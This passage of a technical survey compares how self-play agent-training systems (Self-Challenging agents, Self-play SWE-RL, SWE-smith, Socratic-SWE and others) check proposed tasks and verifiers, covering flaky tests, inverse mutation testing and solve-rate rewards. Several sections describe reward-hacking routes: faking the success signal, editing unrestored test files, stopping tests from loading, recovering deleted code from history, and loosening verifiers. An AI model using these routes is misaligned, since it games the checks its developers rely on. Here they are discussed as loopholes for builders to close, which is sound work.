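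| Kind of wrong solution | Example for a retail task |
|---|---|
| Initial state | The solver changes nothing |
| Partial | The customer asks for two returns and the solver makes one |
| Near miss | The solver returns the right item but refunds the wrong account |
| Regression | The solver makes the right return and also cancels another order |
| Attack | The solver fakes the sign of success that the verifier looks for |

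The thermostat verifier would miss the cancelled order, because it reads only one order. A failure case could reveal this, but only if the proposer included damage outside the task it was writing.

The failure cases contain tool calls but no conversation, so they cannot represent a solver that tells the customer the wrong refund amount or skips a confirmation the shop requires. A verifier that reads only the database cannot detect these errors either. *Veritas* (2026), a system for generating verifiers for agent tasks, instructs its model to check that the necessary actions, preconditions and communications happened.

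A failure case that does nothing has a drawback too, because the filter would discard tasks in which the agent should refuse the request. The database should stay unchanged in those tasks, so a sound verifier that reads only the database will accept inaction. Zhou and colleagues found that 40% of TauBench's airline tasks counted as successful when the agent took no action, and they removed those tasks from their experiments to reduce noise.

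### Verifiers that reject good solutions

For Llama-3.1-8B, failure cases mainly solved the problem of lenient verifiers. Newer models more often write verifiers that are too strict. Yin and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, to write verifiers from a task's instruction and environment. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. On tasks that check the state of an environment, which include tasks from TauBench's successor, the models' verifiers accepted an average of 27.7% of valid solutions.

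Most of these false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every test solution for their task. A filter that tried only failure cases would admit all of these verifiers. Code-as-Task catches them by also requiring the verifier to accept a working reference solution, while its failure cases catch verifiers that accept wrong solutions.

One retail exchange task shows why the solution has to be run. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, carried out the exchange and wrote a verifier that used the resulting database as its standard for success. This verifier accepted all nine valid solutions. In a different agent framework, the same model wrote a verifier that relied on replaying an exchange the model had never managed to execute, and it accepted none of the nine. Both verifiers rejected all eight invalid solutions.

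One working solution is still weak evidence that a verifier is correct, because the solution may share the verifier's mistaken assumptions. In a banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted tools and left out a harmless query that the task allowed. Its test solution didn't use that query, so testing could not reveal the omission, and the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. A Code-as-Task proposer, which writes both the verifier and the solution, can easily build the same assumption into each, even though its setting is easier than *VerifierBench*, where the model has to write a verifier for somebody else's task. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found a shared error or untested assumption of this kind in 28.5% of the failed submissions it analysed.

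Yin and colleagues therefore recommend testing a verifier on other solutions that the task permits. If a task involves returning two items, for example, a builder could run the returns in both orders. A verifier that requires one fixed order would accept the reference solution and reject the alternative.

### Instructions that leave something out

The thermostat task passes every check in the filter, yet the paper gives it as an example of a bad task. Its instruction includes the item number and the PayPal account but doesn't identify the customer, so the solver can't find the customer's account.

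The filter misses this because it never uses the instruction. It runs the reference solution and the failure cases against the verifier. The reference solution already contains the order number that the proposer found while exploring, so the task can pass even when the instruction omits something essential.

The solver cannot recover the missing information by asking the simulated customer, whose prompt forbids inventing details. If the solver asks for an order number that the instruction lacks, the customer is supposed to say it doesn't remember.

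Zhou and colleagues found that incomplete instructions were the main cause of the remaining false negatives. For example, one instruction asks to return "one of my latest orders" without saying which. An editing step may be part of the cause. After generating the retail tasks, Zhou and colleagues removed order numbers from the instructions so that the solver would have to log in to the customer's account first. The task still works if the instruction gives a name and email address and describes the order well enough to identify it. Otherwise, removing the number can make a usable task impossible.

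The effect of such a task depends on the training method. In the main self-improvement experiments, the solver trains only on rewarded attempts, so an impossible task just wastes computing time. Under GRPO it can do harm, because if one attempt guesses the right order and seven sensible attempts do not, training pushes the solver away from the sensible attempts.

Zhou and colleagues left open the problem of incomplete instructions. *ProgAgent* (2026), which also trains agents to use tools, addresses this problem by having an independent agent write and run its own solution to each task. That agent then checks whether the tools, the environment and the verifier are consistent with the instruction, and tasks with problems go back for repair. This is a more direct test than running the proposer's solution, provided the second agent doesn't see that solution. The check also depends on the agent's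 judgement, which may fail on the same ambiguities.

### A narrower range of tasks from the weaker model

A filter that discards 95% of proposals may also change what kind of tasks remain. Zhou and colleagues compared the retail tasks before and after filtering, using the length of the reference solution as a measure of difficulty. For Llama-3.1-8B, difficulty varied widely before filtering and less afterward. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the distribution of difficulty stayed similar.

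The paper's interpretation is that the filter removes the poor proposals typical of weak models and preserves the variety of valid tasks. But with a weaker model, the filter may also remove many sound tasks because their solutions are long. If a proposer gets each tool call right 80% of the time, a solution with one call works 80% of the time and a solution with five calls only 33% of the time, so the filter removes most of the longer tasks, including sound ones. At 98% per call, the figures are 98% and 90%, so the filter hardly changes the mix of short and long tasks.

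Requiring a reference solution thus limits the proposer to tasks that it can solve while writing them. The tasks can still be harder for the solver, because the proposer can explore first and pick a goal it has already reached, while the solver has to work from a conversation. Absolute Zero's deduction tasks don't have this limit, because the executor finds the answer.

### Training results

Zhou and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS 2025. In the main self-improvement experiments, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 800 tasks, made 12,000 attempts at them and trained on the successful ones. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that the model completed on a single attempt:

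| Model | Calculation | Web browsing | Retail | Airline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3 | 16.2 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 12.0 |
| Trained with PAE | 27.6 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
| Trained with Self-Challenging | 31.8 | 44.9 | 13.0 | 4.2 | 23.5 |

The average nearly doubled, while PAE, with the same model as judge, gained less than one point. This is good evidence for the whole system but little evidence about the failure cases. More than 60% of the average gain comes from web browsing, where the printed prompt requires only an instruction and an expected answer from the proposer. In web browsing and Calculation, the verifier compares the solver's final answer with a stored one, so wrong answers fail automatically.

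Failure cases matter most in Retail and Airline, where the gains were 4.1 and 1.7 points. The Airline scores are consistent with a test of 30 tasks with four attempts each. If that was the test, successful attempts rose from three to five.

PAE differs from Self-Challenging in its proposer as well as its judge. The proposer doesn't explore the environment before writing a task, so its instructions are vaguer. In a second experiment, Llama-3.1-70B attempted the tasks and the smaller model learned from all of the larger model's attempts, whether or not they earned reward, so neither the verifier nor the judge influenced training. Self-Challenging still did better, but only by 32.2% to 30.1%. This suggests that accurate rewards account for much of the larger gap in self-improvement, though the stronger teacher may also have compensated for vague tasks. Nobody has yet measured the effect of the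 failure cases directly by training one model with them and another without.

The training method also made a large difference. On the same Calculation tasks, reinforcement learning with fresh attempts raised the score to 43.2%, while training on stored successes reached 31.8%. Reinforcement learning was less stable, and GRPO fell to 0% at the end of training when its settings were poorly tuned.

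Zhou and colleagues also compared their Calculation tasks with 800 tasks made with more human help. They wrote five seed tasks by hand for each of four subjects, modelled on the benchmark's test tasks, and asked Llama-3.1-8B for similar ones. The model then tried each new task 16 times. The researchers used its most common answer as the answer key and kept tasks on which 25% to 50% of the attempts gave that answer, inspecting the tasks by hand along the way. Training on this set gave better test results than training on the self-proposed set.

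The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of validity, because the human-guided tasks also resembled the test more closely. Their answer keys came from a vote among the model's own attempts, which is weaker evidence of correctness than a checked reference solution. The better result may therefore be due more to the choice of tasks than to the accuracy of the marking.

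## Checking that an injected bug is real: Self-play SWE-RL

In Self-Challenging agents, the proposer has to write a new verifier for every task, and weak models often write bad ones. Self-play SWE-RL uses tests from real software projects instead. The proposer breaks a working project, the solver tries to repair it, and the project's own tests check the repair. Because the original code shows that a repair exists, the filter has to check little about solvability. It mainly checks that the proposer's change breaks something and that the tests detect the damage.

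### Five files that define a bug

Wei and colleagues start from a repository, the folder that contains a project's code, its tests and the record of its past changes. It comes inside a Docker image, a packaged copy of a computer system with everything the project needs to run. Nobody tells the proposer which programming language the project uses, where the tests are or how to run them. The proposer finds out by using a command line and a text editor, and then submits five files:

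- The test script runs a selection of the project's existing tests.
- The list of test files names the files that the training code will restore to their original versions before it marks a repair.
- The output parser is a Python program that reads the printed output of a test run and records each test as passed or failed.
- The bug patch is a set of line changes that breaks the code.
- The test-weakening patch deletes or loosens some of the tests that would reveal the bug.

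Suppose a repository calculates invoices, with the discount code in `discount.py` and the tax code in `tax.py`. A $100 order with a 10% discount and 20% tax should come to $108. The bug patch deletes the lines that subtract the discount and the lines that add the tax, so the program charges $100. One test checks that the total is $108, and the test-weakening patch changes it to check only that the total is positive.

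The test-weakening patch imitates real projects, where bugs go unnoticed because no existing test catches them. Its reverse defines the solver's task. The solver receives this reversed patch, which strengthens the tests so that the current code fails, and has to change the code until it passes.

The main system prompts the proposer either to remove substantial pieces of code from several files or to undo past fixes that it finds in the project's history. Both prompts limit the test run to 90 seconds and forbid comments that reveal the bug.

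### The seven checks

The filter applies seven checks to the five files:

1. **Test files.** Every listed test file must exist in the original repository, and the list must include every file that the test-weakening patch changes. Otherwise a loosened test would stay loose during marking, and the solver could earn reward without repairing anything.
2. **Output parser.** The parser must turn the printed output into a result for each test. This stops tasks whose results the training code cannot read, for example because the parser reports only a total.
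3. **Test script.** On the original code, the script must produce more than a set number of passing tests. This stops tasks whose tests cannot run or already fail. It also stops tasks with so few tests that a repair could damage the rest of the program unnoticed.
4. **Bug scope.** The bug patch must change a minimum number of files, which stops the simplest one-file edits.
5. **Bug validity.** A minimum number of tests that passed on the original code must fail on the buggy code. This stops changes that have no effect, such as a renamed variable, and changes to code that the selected tests never run.
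6. **Test weakening.** Some of the failing tests must pass after the test-weakening patch. This stops tasks in which the solver's instructions have nothing to do with the bug.
7. **Inverse mutation testing.** Every file in the bug patch must contribute to the failures. This stops a proposer from padding a one-file bug with harmless edits to other files in order to satisfy the bug scope check.

A proposal that fails any check earns the proposer the lowest possible reward. If it passes them all, the training code records two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the buggy code and must pass after the repair. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the buggy code and must still pass after the repair, which catches repairs that break something else.

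The rules require the list of test files to cover the weakened files, but not every file that the script runs. If the proposer leaves a file off the list, the solver can edit it and the edit will still be there at marking. A builder can avoid this by recording which test files the script loads and restoring all of them.

The builder also has to decide how to treat tests that disappear from the output. If a bug stops a test file from loading, the test program may print one error for the whole file and no results for the tests inside it. The marking code should count these missing tests as failures, or a solver could earn reward by preventing tests from loading. The test-weakening check raises a similar problem because the prompts allow the proposer to delete whole tests. A deleted test has no result, so the builder has to decide whether it satisfies a rule that requires failing tests to pass.

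The bug validity check sets a minimum number of failures but no maximum, so a syntax error that stops the program from starting would satisfy it. The prompts forbid such errors, and the test-weakening check would catch many of them, because loosening the expected total does not make a test pass when the program cannot start. Other systems have explicit rules against such bugs. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires a chosen set of tests outside the bug's target to keep passing, and *SWE-TRACE* (2026) requires failures that are reproducible and leave the repository usable.

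### Getting more proposals through

Proposers can quickly learn to pass this kind of check. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trained a bug generator with reinforcement learning for 30 steps. The share of valid patches rose from 58% to 97%, and that of valid bugs from 32% to 79%. On the training tasks, the median usable bug broke one test before training and five afterward. Breaking more tests makes a bug more likely to pass a rule that requires a minimum number of failures, but not necessarily harder or more useful to repair.

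*SWE-TRACE* increased the share of injected bugs that survived filtering by injecting them only into functions that the tests exercise. In 25 repositories, the share rose from 35.0% to 50.7%.

### Inverse mutation testing on two files

Mutation testing is an old method for measuring the quality of tests by making small random changes to correct code and counting how many the tests catch. Wei and colleagues instead use the tests to measure the quality of the bug. They start from the fully broken code, restore one file to its original version, and run the original tests. If at least one failing test now passes, that file contributes to the bug. They then break the file again and repeat with the next one. If any file contributes nothing, the filter discards the whole bug.

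The invoice program shows three possible results:

| Bug | Tests that fail | After restoring `discount.py` | After restoring `tax.py` | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both files are broken, and each has a test of its own | Discount, tax and total | The discount test passes | The tax test passes | Accept |
| `discount.py` is broken, but `tax.py` has only a renamed variable | Discount and total | Both tests pass | Nothing changes | Reject |
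| Both files are broken, but the only test checks the total | Total | The total is $90, so the test fails | The total is $120, so the test fails | Reject |

The rule is right in the first two cases but wrong in the third. In the third case, both files contribute because the solver has to repair both to reach $108, but restoring either one alone fixes nothing.

In symbols, let F(S) be the set of tests that fail when the files in S are broken. For a bug in the set of files B, the rule requires that for every file f in B,

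`F(B) contains at least one test that F(B without f) does not`

In the third case, the total test fails whether both files are broken, only `discount.py` is broken, or only `tax.py` is broken. The set of failing tests is the same each time, so neither file meets the condition.

The rule therefore favours files with their own tests. It can remove genuine bugs from projects that rely on end-to-end tests, in which one test runs through many files. Some of these bugs may make valuable tasks, because the solver has to find several faults before any test passes. Wei and colleagues don't report how often the rule rejects such bugs.

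A builder could add the opposite check, which breaks one file at a time in the original code and looks for a failing test. Breaking only `discount.py` gives a total of $120 and breaking only `tax.py` gives $90, so this check accepts the third bug. But it fails on a different kind of bug. Suppose both files refuse a discount above 100%, and the bug removes both safeguards. Removing only one has no visible effect because the other still works, so the opposite check would wrongly classify both changes as harmless. Inverse mutation testing accepts this bug because restoring either safeguard repairs the program.

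With two files, counting a file as relevant when it passes either check is always correct, but it takes two extra test runs. With three files, this rule can still fail. If a test fails only when at least two of the three files are broken, restoring one file does not make the test pass and breaking one file alone does not make it fail, so no file passes either check.

*BuggyMLE* (2026), which injects bugs into machine learning code, handles overlapping bugs differently. To find a minimal set of changes whose removal repairs the program, it ranks the changes and reverts them one by one, leaving each reverted, until the program's normal performance returns. In the third invoice case, this procedure would restore `discount.py`, produce no improvement, then restore `tax.py` as well and identify both files. The order matters because a harmless change near the top of the ranking would also end up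 in the set. A builder can remove such a change from the set by reapplying each change and checking whether the program still works.

### No check repeats a run

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for example because it depends on timing or a network connection. The seven checks run the tests on several versions of the code, but none reruns them on the same version to compare results. Wei and colleagues leave flaky tests to the proposer, warning it in the prompt that tests may fail on the original code because of flakiness and instructing it to exclude any that do. But a test that fails one run in five on average has an 80% chance of passing the first time the proposer runs it.

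A flaky test can make a harmless patch look like a bug. Suppose a patch makes harmless edits to two files, the filter requires only one failing test, and one test fails at random with probability p. The patch passes if this test passes on the original code, fails on the "buggy" code, passes after the test-weakening patch, and passes again after each of the two files is restored. If these five runs are independent, the probability is

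`p × (1 − p)⁴`

For p = 0.2, this probability is 8.2%. It would fall to 0.3% if the filter ran the buggy code three times and required the test to fail every time. Requiring several different tests to fail would also reduce it.

Flaky tests also cause problems when the bug is genuine, because a repair earns reward only if all the tests pass. If a script contains 50 tests and each fails at random once in a thousand runs, a correct repair goes unrewarded about 5% of the time. The test script check makes this more likely by requiring many tests.

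### What the solver sees and how its repair is marked

To build the solver's workspace, the training code applies the bug patch and then the test-weakening patch to the original repository. It then deletes the project's history and saves the result as a new first version. Otherwise, a solver could look up the deleted discount code in the history and copy it back. Wei and colleagues cite a 2025 report of this loophole in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues.

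The original code may survive elsewhere in the image. For example, Python stores compiled copies of source files, and an installer may have put a second copy of the package in a system folder. A builder should look for these copies too.

The solver submits its repair as a patch. To grade it, the training code rebuilds the buggy repository, applies the patch, restores the listed test files to their original versions, and runs the test script. Restoring the files undoes any changes the solver made to them, such as editing a test to accept a total of $100. The solver's reward is +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

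This arrangement avoids a common fault in Self-Challenging tasks, where the instruction could leave out something the verifier required. The solver reads the same test lines that will be used to grade its repair. Some tests may still fail after the weakening, but the solver can run those in its workspace and is prompted to make them pass too.

However, the solver could write code that satisfies those tests and little else. Wei and colleagues did not observe this, but they suggest keeping some tests private in future versions. They also tried having the model describe each bug in English, as a user would. The model often copied the tests or wrote nonsense, and over time its descriptions all followed the same pattern.

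### Failed repairs become new tasks

When a repair fails, the training code can apply the failed patch on top of the original bug and give the solver the resulting code as a new task, which Wei and colleagues call a higher-order bug. In the invoice example, a solver might restore the discount but calculate the tax on the full price. The next task starts from a program that charges $90 + $20 = $110, and the solver only has to find the mistake in the tax.

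These tasks add variety because a failed repair contains the kind of mistake a programmer makes while working, whereas when a bug is made by deleting code, the solver mostly has to write the missing part from scratch. They can also be easier than the original task, because part of the work is already done. Wei and colleagues stop at second-order bugs because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing ones.

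The seven checks apply only to first-order bugs. The evidence for a second-order bug is a failed marking run, which a flaky test can cause even when the repair was correct. In that case, the new task contains nothing to fix. A builder should rerun the failing tests before creating a second-order task.

### Gains for one 32-billion-parameter model

Wei and colleagues presented the system at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They trained one model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on the 731 public problems of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The model did not set a record on either benchmark.

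The paired standard error on SWE-bench Verified is typically about 2%, so a gain of 10.4 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The solver trained only on test changes, while both benchmarks describe their problems in English, so the improvement carried over to a different kind of instruction. Throughout training, the self-play model also stayed ahead of a comparison model that used the same repositories and training settings but learned from issues and tests that people had written or selected.

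Other groups have obtained smaller gains with their own versions of the method. In *Socratic-SWE*, Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 36,000 tasks over three rounds. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 42.6% to 47.0%, and two more rounds raised it only to 48.0%. Liang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%, a gain about as large as the variation between their evaluation runs.

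Both groups used the method as a baseline for their own systems and worked on a smaller scale than Wei and colleagues, who used 512 H100 graphics processors for a standard training run. Xiao and colleagues used eight A100s. The results do not show whether the smaller gains come from the scale, the models or details of the implementation.

### Valid bugs differ in how much they teach

Wei and colleagues compared three ways of prompting the proposer by average score over all 1,231 benchmark problems. A plain request to introduce bugs worked least well, and the proposer mostly made superficial one-line changes, such as replacing `var = 0` with `var = 1`. Asking it to remove larger pieces of code worked better, and mixing removals with reversed historical changes worked best. All three methods improved the model, and Wei and colleagues describe the differences between them as subtle. They say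 the mix worked best because historical changes produce more varied and realistic bugs. The checks cannot distinguish realistic bugs from superficial ones, because unit tests certify correctness but not realism, as Choi, Kaya and colleagues point out in *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair*.

A second experiment trained the two roles separately. A model trained only to propose bugs got worse at solving real issues. A model trained only to repair bugs did worse than the full system, even though its bugs came from earlier self-play runs and had already passed checks for validity, solvability and duplicates.

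Wei and colleagues conclude that the proposer and solver need to keep developing together. The experiment leaves two explanations open. The repair-only model trained on a fixed set of bugs that did not change as it improved, and it never practised proposing bugs, which involves finding the right tests and working out how the code fits together. Training a model only on repairs, but with new bugs from a separate, improving proposer, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

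None of these experiments removed the validity checks, so they do not show how much the checks contribute. The closest evidence is still Pu and colleagues' experiment on short Python programs, in which training without a filter collapsed.

### SWE-smith: one test must break

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) used execution to filter injected bugs before Self-play SWE-RL did. It built 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories by applying each candidate patch, running the tests, and keeping the patch if it broke at least one test that had passed before. It also discarded patches that made the tests run for more than two minutes.

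The rule could be this simple because one author had already checked the installation and test commands for each repository and written the output parsers, which took about 20 hours in total. Self-play SWE-RL gives this work to the proposer, so its filter needs extra checks for the test files, the parser and the script.

Yang and colleagues created bugs in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on repairs for each kind. A stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, supplied the repairs. The table gives the share of candidates that broke a test, the typical size of the edit and the trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified:

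| Source of the bug | Candidates that broke a test | Median lines edited | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a bug on request | 56.0% | 3 | 5.7% |
| A program alters the code by fixed rules | 40.2% | 5 | 8.6% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 24 | 8.8% |
| A model undoes a past change | 33.8% | 14 | 9.2% |

The method with the highest yield produced the least useful training data. The scores have an uncertainty of about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the order of the last three methods means little, but the gap between them and the first method is larger than that uncertainty. Wei and colleagues also found that direct requests for bugs work worst. Choosing an injection method by how many bugs pass the filter could therefore produce less useful training data.

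The rewritten functions are a special case because the prompt asks for a correct function and does not mention bugs. The filter keeps the incorrect attempts, so the bugs are mistakes a model made while trying to write working code, much like second-order bugs.

### Socratic-SWE: repeated runs and a test of the repair

Xiao and colleagues use past attempts by the solver to find its weaknesses and then ask a proposer for bugs that target them. Their filter has four stages and stops at the first failure:

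1. The format stage checks that the task and its tests are well formed.
2. The grounding stage checks that the files and functions mentioned in the task exist in the repository.
3. The execution stage runs the tests and requires stable results over repeated runs. The standard setting is three reruns.
4. The semantic stage requires the tests to fail on the broken code and pass on a repaired version.

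The execution stage runs the tests three times to catch inconsistent results, which Self-play SWE-RL addresses only in its prompt. Three runs will still miss most tests that rarely fail, as will the two runs in Absolute Zero.

The semantic stage also runs code. In the paper's worked example, the filter reverses the bug patch and requires the tests to pass again. Because the original code passed these tests earlier, a failure now can reveal lasting side effects from running the broken program. For example, if the broken program damaged a stored database during the tests, they would still fail after the code was restored.

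The proposer may change only one production file and must introduce exactly one mistake. This removes the need for inverse mutation testing, which avoids the risk of rejecting bugs whose effects overlap, but it also rules out tasks that require repairs in several files. Because the solver receives a written description of the problem, the filter must also reject descriptions that reveal the repair.

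After three rounds, Socratic-SWE reached 50.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 47.0% for Xiao and colleagues' version of Self-play SWE-RL. The two systems also choose and reward bugs differently, so this gap is not evidence for the four-stage filter. When Xiao and colleagues removed the information about the solver's weaknesses, Socratic-SWE's score fell to 46.2%, but they did not test the system without its filter. Proposing and validating tasks took 4.2 of the 15 hours in each round, so checking adds a manageable amount of time.

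### Recursive synthesis: cheap checks first and limited repairs

*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to tasks that an agent completes on a command line. A model adds steps to an existing task's reference solution, rather than injecting a bug, and then updates the verifier and the instruction to match. Each accepted task can become the starting point for a harder one. Fifteen rounds produced 37,484 new tasks from 639 starting tasks, for about five cents per new task.

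Two sets of checks run before any of the task's code. The first compares the new task with its parent:

| Part of the task | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task files | At least three have changed |
| Reference solution | At least eight lines have changed |
| Verifier | At least twelve lines have changed |
| Instruction | At most 180 words and 1.6 times the parent's length, with no step-by-step recipe or private test paths |

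These limits stop superficial rewrites, such as a task that only adds another test, but like any count of changed lines, they are easy to satisfy with padding. The second set looks for contradictions between the files. For example, it rejects a task if its setup copies a file that does not exist, or if the verifier requires a report that neither the solution nor the environment creates. Finding such errors by reading the files takes fewer resources than building a sandbox.

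The remaining tasks go to a fresh sandbox, where the reference solution runs once and must receive full reward from the verifier. If it fails, a model can use the error logs to repair the task, for at most two rounds. A repaired task must pass the contradiction check again and then run in a new sandbox.

The repair rules address a problem also found in Self-Challenging agents, where a proposer can make a failing solution pass by loosening the verifier. Li and colleagues forbid repairs that weaken the verifier's checks, remove its protection against shortcuts or reveal private requirements in the instruction. A builder who adopts these rules should enforce them outside the repair model, for example by saving several wrong solutions before the repair and confirming afterward that the verifier still rejects them.

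In each round, between 74.5% and 81.5% of the candidates passed, while only 5.2% did in Self-Challenging agents. This is not a fair comparison of the two proposers, because Li and colleagues used a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which started from working tasks and could repair its mistakes. In a small trial, 74.1% of tasks passed when the model wrote the solution before the instruction, compared with 55.0% when it wrote the instruction first.

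The filter is also less strict in one respect, because its sandbox stage runs only the reference solution. The prompts call for a verifier that rejects placeholders and other shortcuts, but a verifier that accepts everything would still pass this stage. The failure cases in Self-Challenging agents would detect such a verifier.

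## Screening by solve rate, and how a proposer can satisfy every check

The filters described so far check for evidence that a task is possible before the solver attempts it. Self-Challenging agents use a reference solution as evidence, and Self-play SWE-RL uses the project's original code. Some proposers cannot supply such evidence. For example, a model can write a mathematical statement without knowing whether it is true. The solver's attempts are then the only evidence, and training systems use the solve rate to judge both whether a task is possible and whether it is hard enough to be useful.

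### What a solve rate shows

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) train a proposer to write mathematical statements in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs. The proposer supplies no proof. The solver tries to prove each statement eight times, and if the compiler accepts any attempt, the statement is provable. In ordinary coding, an accepted attempt does not guarantee that the task can be solved, because a weak test can accept a wrong program.

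The solve rate is useful even when a reference solution exists, because the solver may still be unable to find one. For example, an Absolute Zero abduction task built on a hash function would have a solve rate of zero.

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) shows that most existing training methods, like GRPO, cannot learn from questions with a solve rate of zero or one. Its method favours questions on which success varies most. For a question with solve probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Models trained this way reached higher final accuracy and could do so in a third of the training steps. But these experiments used existing reasoning datasets, so they don't show how well the method works when the proposer may have written a faulty verifier.

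Some systems apply the same idea by accepting only tasks whose solve rate falls within a fixed range. *GASP* (2026), which trains models on self-proposed coding tasks, accepts the first question in each pair it generates only if the estimated solve rate is between 0.3 and 0.7. Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL instead include the solve rate in the proposer's reward.

### Two rewards with the same target

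Let s be the solve rate. For a task that passes the filter, Absolute Zero gives the proposer

`1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1`

Self-play SWE-RL gives it

`1 − (1 + α)s if 0 < s < 1, and −α if s = 0 or s = 1`

Wei and colleagues set α to 0.8. In both systems, a proposal that fails the filter earns −1. With eight attempts per task, the rewards are:

| Accepted attempts | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL |
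|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.575 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | −0.8 |

The two formulas rank valid tasks in the same order, because multiplying the Absolute Zero reward by 1 + α and subtracting α gives the Self-play SWE-RL reward. They differ in how heavily they penalize a failed check. In Absolute Zero, an invalid proposal scores 1 point below an unsolved valid task. In Self-play SWE-RL, it scores only 0.2 below, although the gap between an unsolved task and the best possible one is larger. The Self-play SWE-RL proposer therefore gains relatively more from getting the difficulty right and less from passing the filter.

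Both rewards seem to favour tasks that are almost impossible, since they rise as s falls towards zero. But s is only an estimate from a few attempts. Suppose the solver has a true probability p of solving the task and makes G independent attempts. The average Absolute Zero reward follows in three steps:

1. The average of s is p, so the average of 1 − s is 1 − p.
2. If every attempt succeeds, 1 − s is already zero, which matches the rule.
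3. If every attempt fails, 1 − s would be 1, but the rule gives 0. This happens with probability (1 − p)^G, so that amount has to come off.

The expected reward in Absolute Zero is therefore

`1 − p − (1 − p)^G`

and stretching and shifting it gives the expected reward in Self-play SWE-RL:

`1 − (1 + α)p − (1 + α)(1 − p)^G`

The slope of either curve is zero when G(1 − p)^(G−1) = 1, so both peak at

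`p = 1 − G^(−1/(G−1))`

The value of α makes no difference to the peak. For G = 8, the best solve probability for the proposer is about 0.26. Wei and colleagues plot the curve and put its peak at around 0.2. The discrepancy matters little, because the curve is nearly flat there:

| True solve probability | Expected reward, Absolute Zero | Expected reward, Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | −0.68 |
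| 5% | 0.29 | −0.28 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 26% | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.20 | −0.44 |

The peak moves from a solve rate of 0.37 with four attempts to 0.17 with sixteen and 0.06 with sixty-four. So a builder who uses more attempts to get a better estimate also pushes the proposer towards harder tasks, perhaps without meaning to.

Other formulas set the target solve rate more directly. Wei and colleagues consider a reward of the form s^a(1 − s)^b, which peaks near s = a/(a + b) when G is large, so a builder can set the target by choosing a and b. *Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest when half the attempts succeed.

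### An unsolved task may still be solvable

If a solver completes a task 5% of the time, the probability that it fails all eight of eight attempts is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. At a solve rate of 1%, the probability is 0.92. A 95% chance of at least one success requires 59 attempts at the 5% rate and 299 at the 1% rate.

Suppose 20 tasks in a batch of 100 are impossible and the solver completes each of the others on 5% of attempts. After eight attempts at each task, about 73 tasks remain unsolved, and 53 of those are possible. A filter that drops every unsolved task would remove all the impossible tasks but also about two-thirds of the possible ones.

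The edges of a pass band are just as uncertain. With eight attempts, a band from 0.3 to 0.7 admits tasks with three, four or five successes. A task with a true solve rate of 0.5 misses this band 29% of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.2 falls inside it 20% of the time.

The solve rate also depends on how varied the solver's attempts are. Bailey and colleagues trained one solver with CISPO, an algorithm that compares attempts within a group, as GRPO does. The solver soon gave nearly the same answer every time, so most solve rates moved to zero or one. The proposer then earned almost no reward and stopped learning, and the system did no better than CISPO without a proposer. When they used another algorithm, which trained the solver only on correct answers to problems with a solve rate of at most 0.5, the solver's answers stayed varied and the proposer kept learning.

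### A second model can show that a task is within reach

SWE-growth, by Liang and colleagues, uses a second model, the teacher, to find solvable tasks among those the solver fails. The teacher's weights do not change during training, and it gets the same tools and budget for each attempt as the solver. The default teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, resolves 38.5% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 27.7% for the untrained solver.

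In a preliminary experiment, Liang and colleagues ran the solver four times on each of 63 injected bugs. It failed every attempt on 47, passed every attempt on three and had mixed results on 13. Almost 80% of the tasks therefore had no differences in reward for GRPO to learn from. The teacher solved 17 of the 47 tasks that the solver always failed at least once, and nine of them at least twice.

A model with the same information and tools could solve those 17 tasks. The other 30 remain undecided. Each has a repair, but it may be impossible to find from what the solver sees, or both models may be too weak to find it.

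Liang and colleagues use the two solve rates to decide what to do with each task:

| Solver's attempts | Teacher's attempts | Use of the task |
|---|---|---|
| All fail | At least half succeed | The solver learns to imitate the teacher's successful repairs |
| Some succeed and some fail | A higher share succeeds | The solver trains on its own attempts with GRPO |
| Any other combination | | The task is left out of training |

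Before GRPO begins, the solver imitates the teacher and then attempts the tasks again. Its performance on these new attempts determines which tasks go to GRPO. In a small sample, the solver had always failed five tasks, but after 12 steps of imitation it solved three of them on some attempts and not others.

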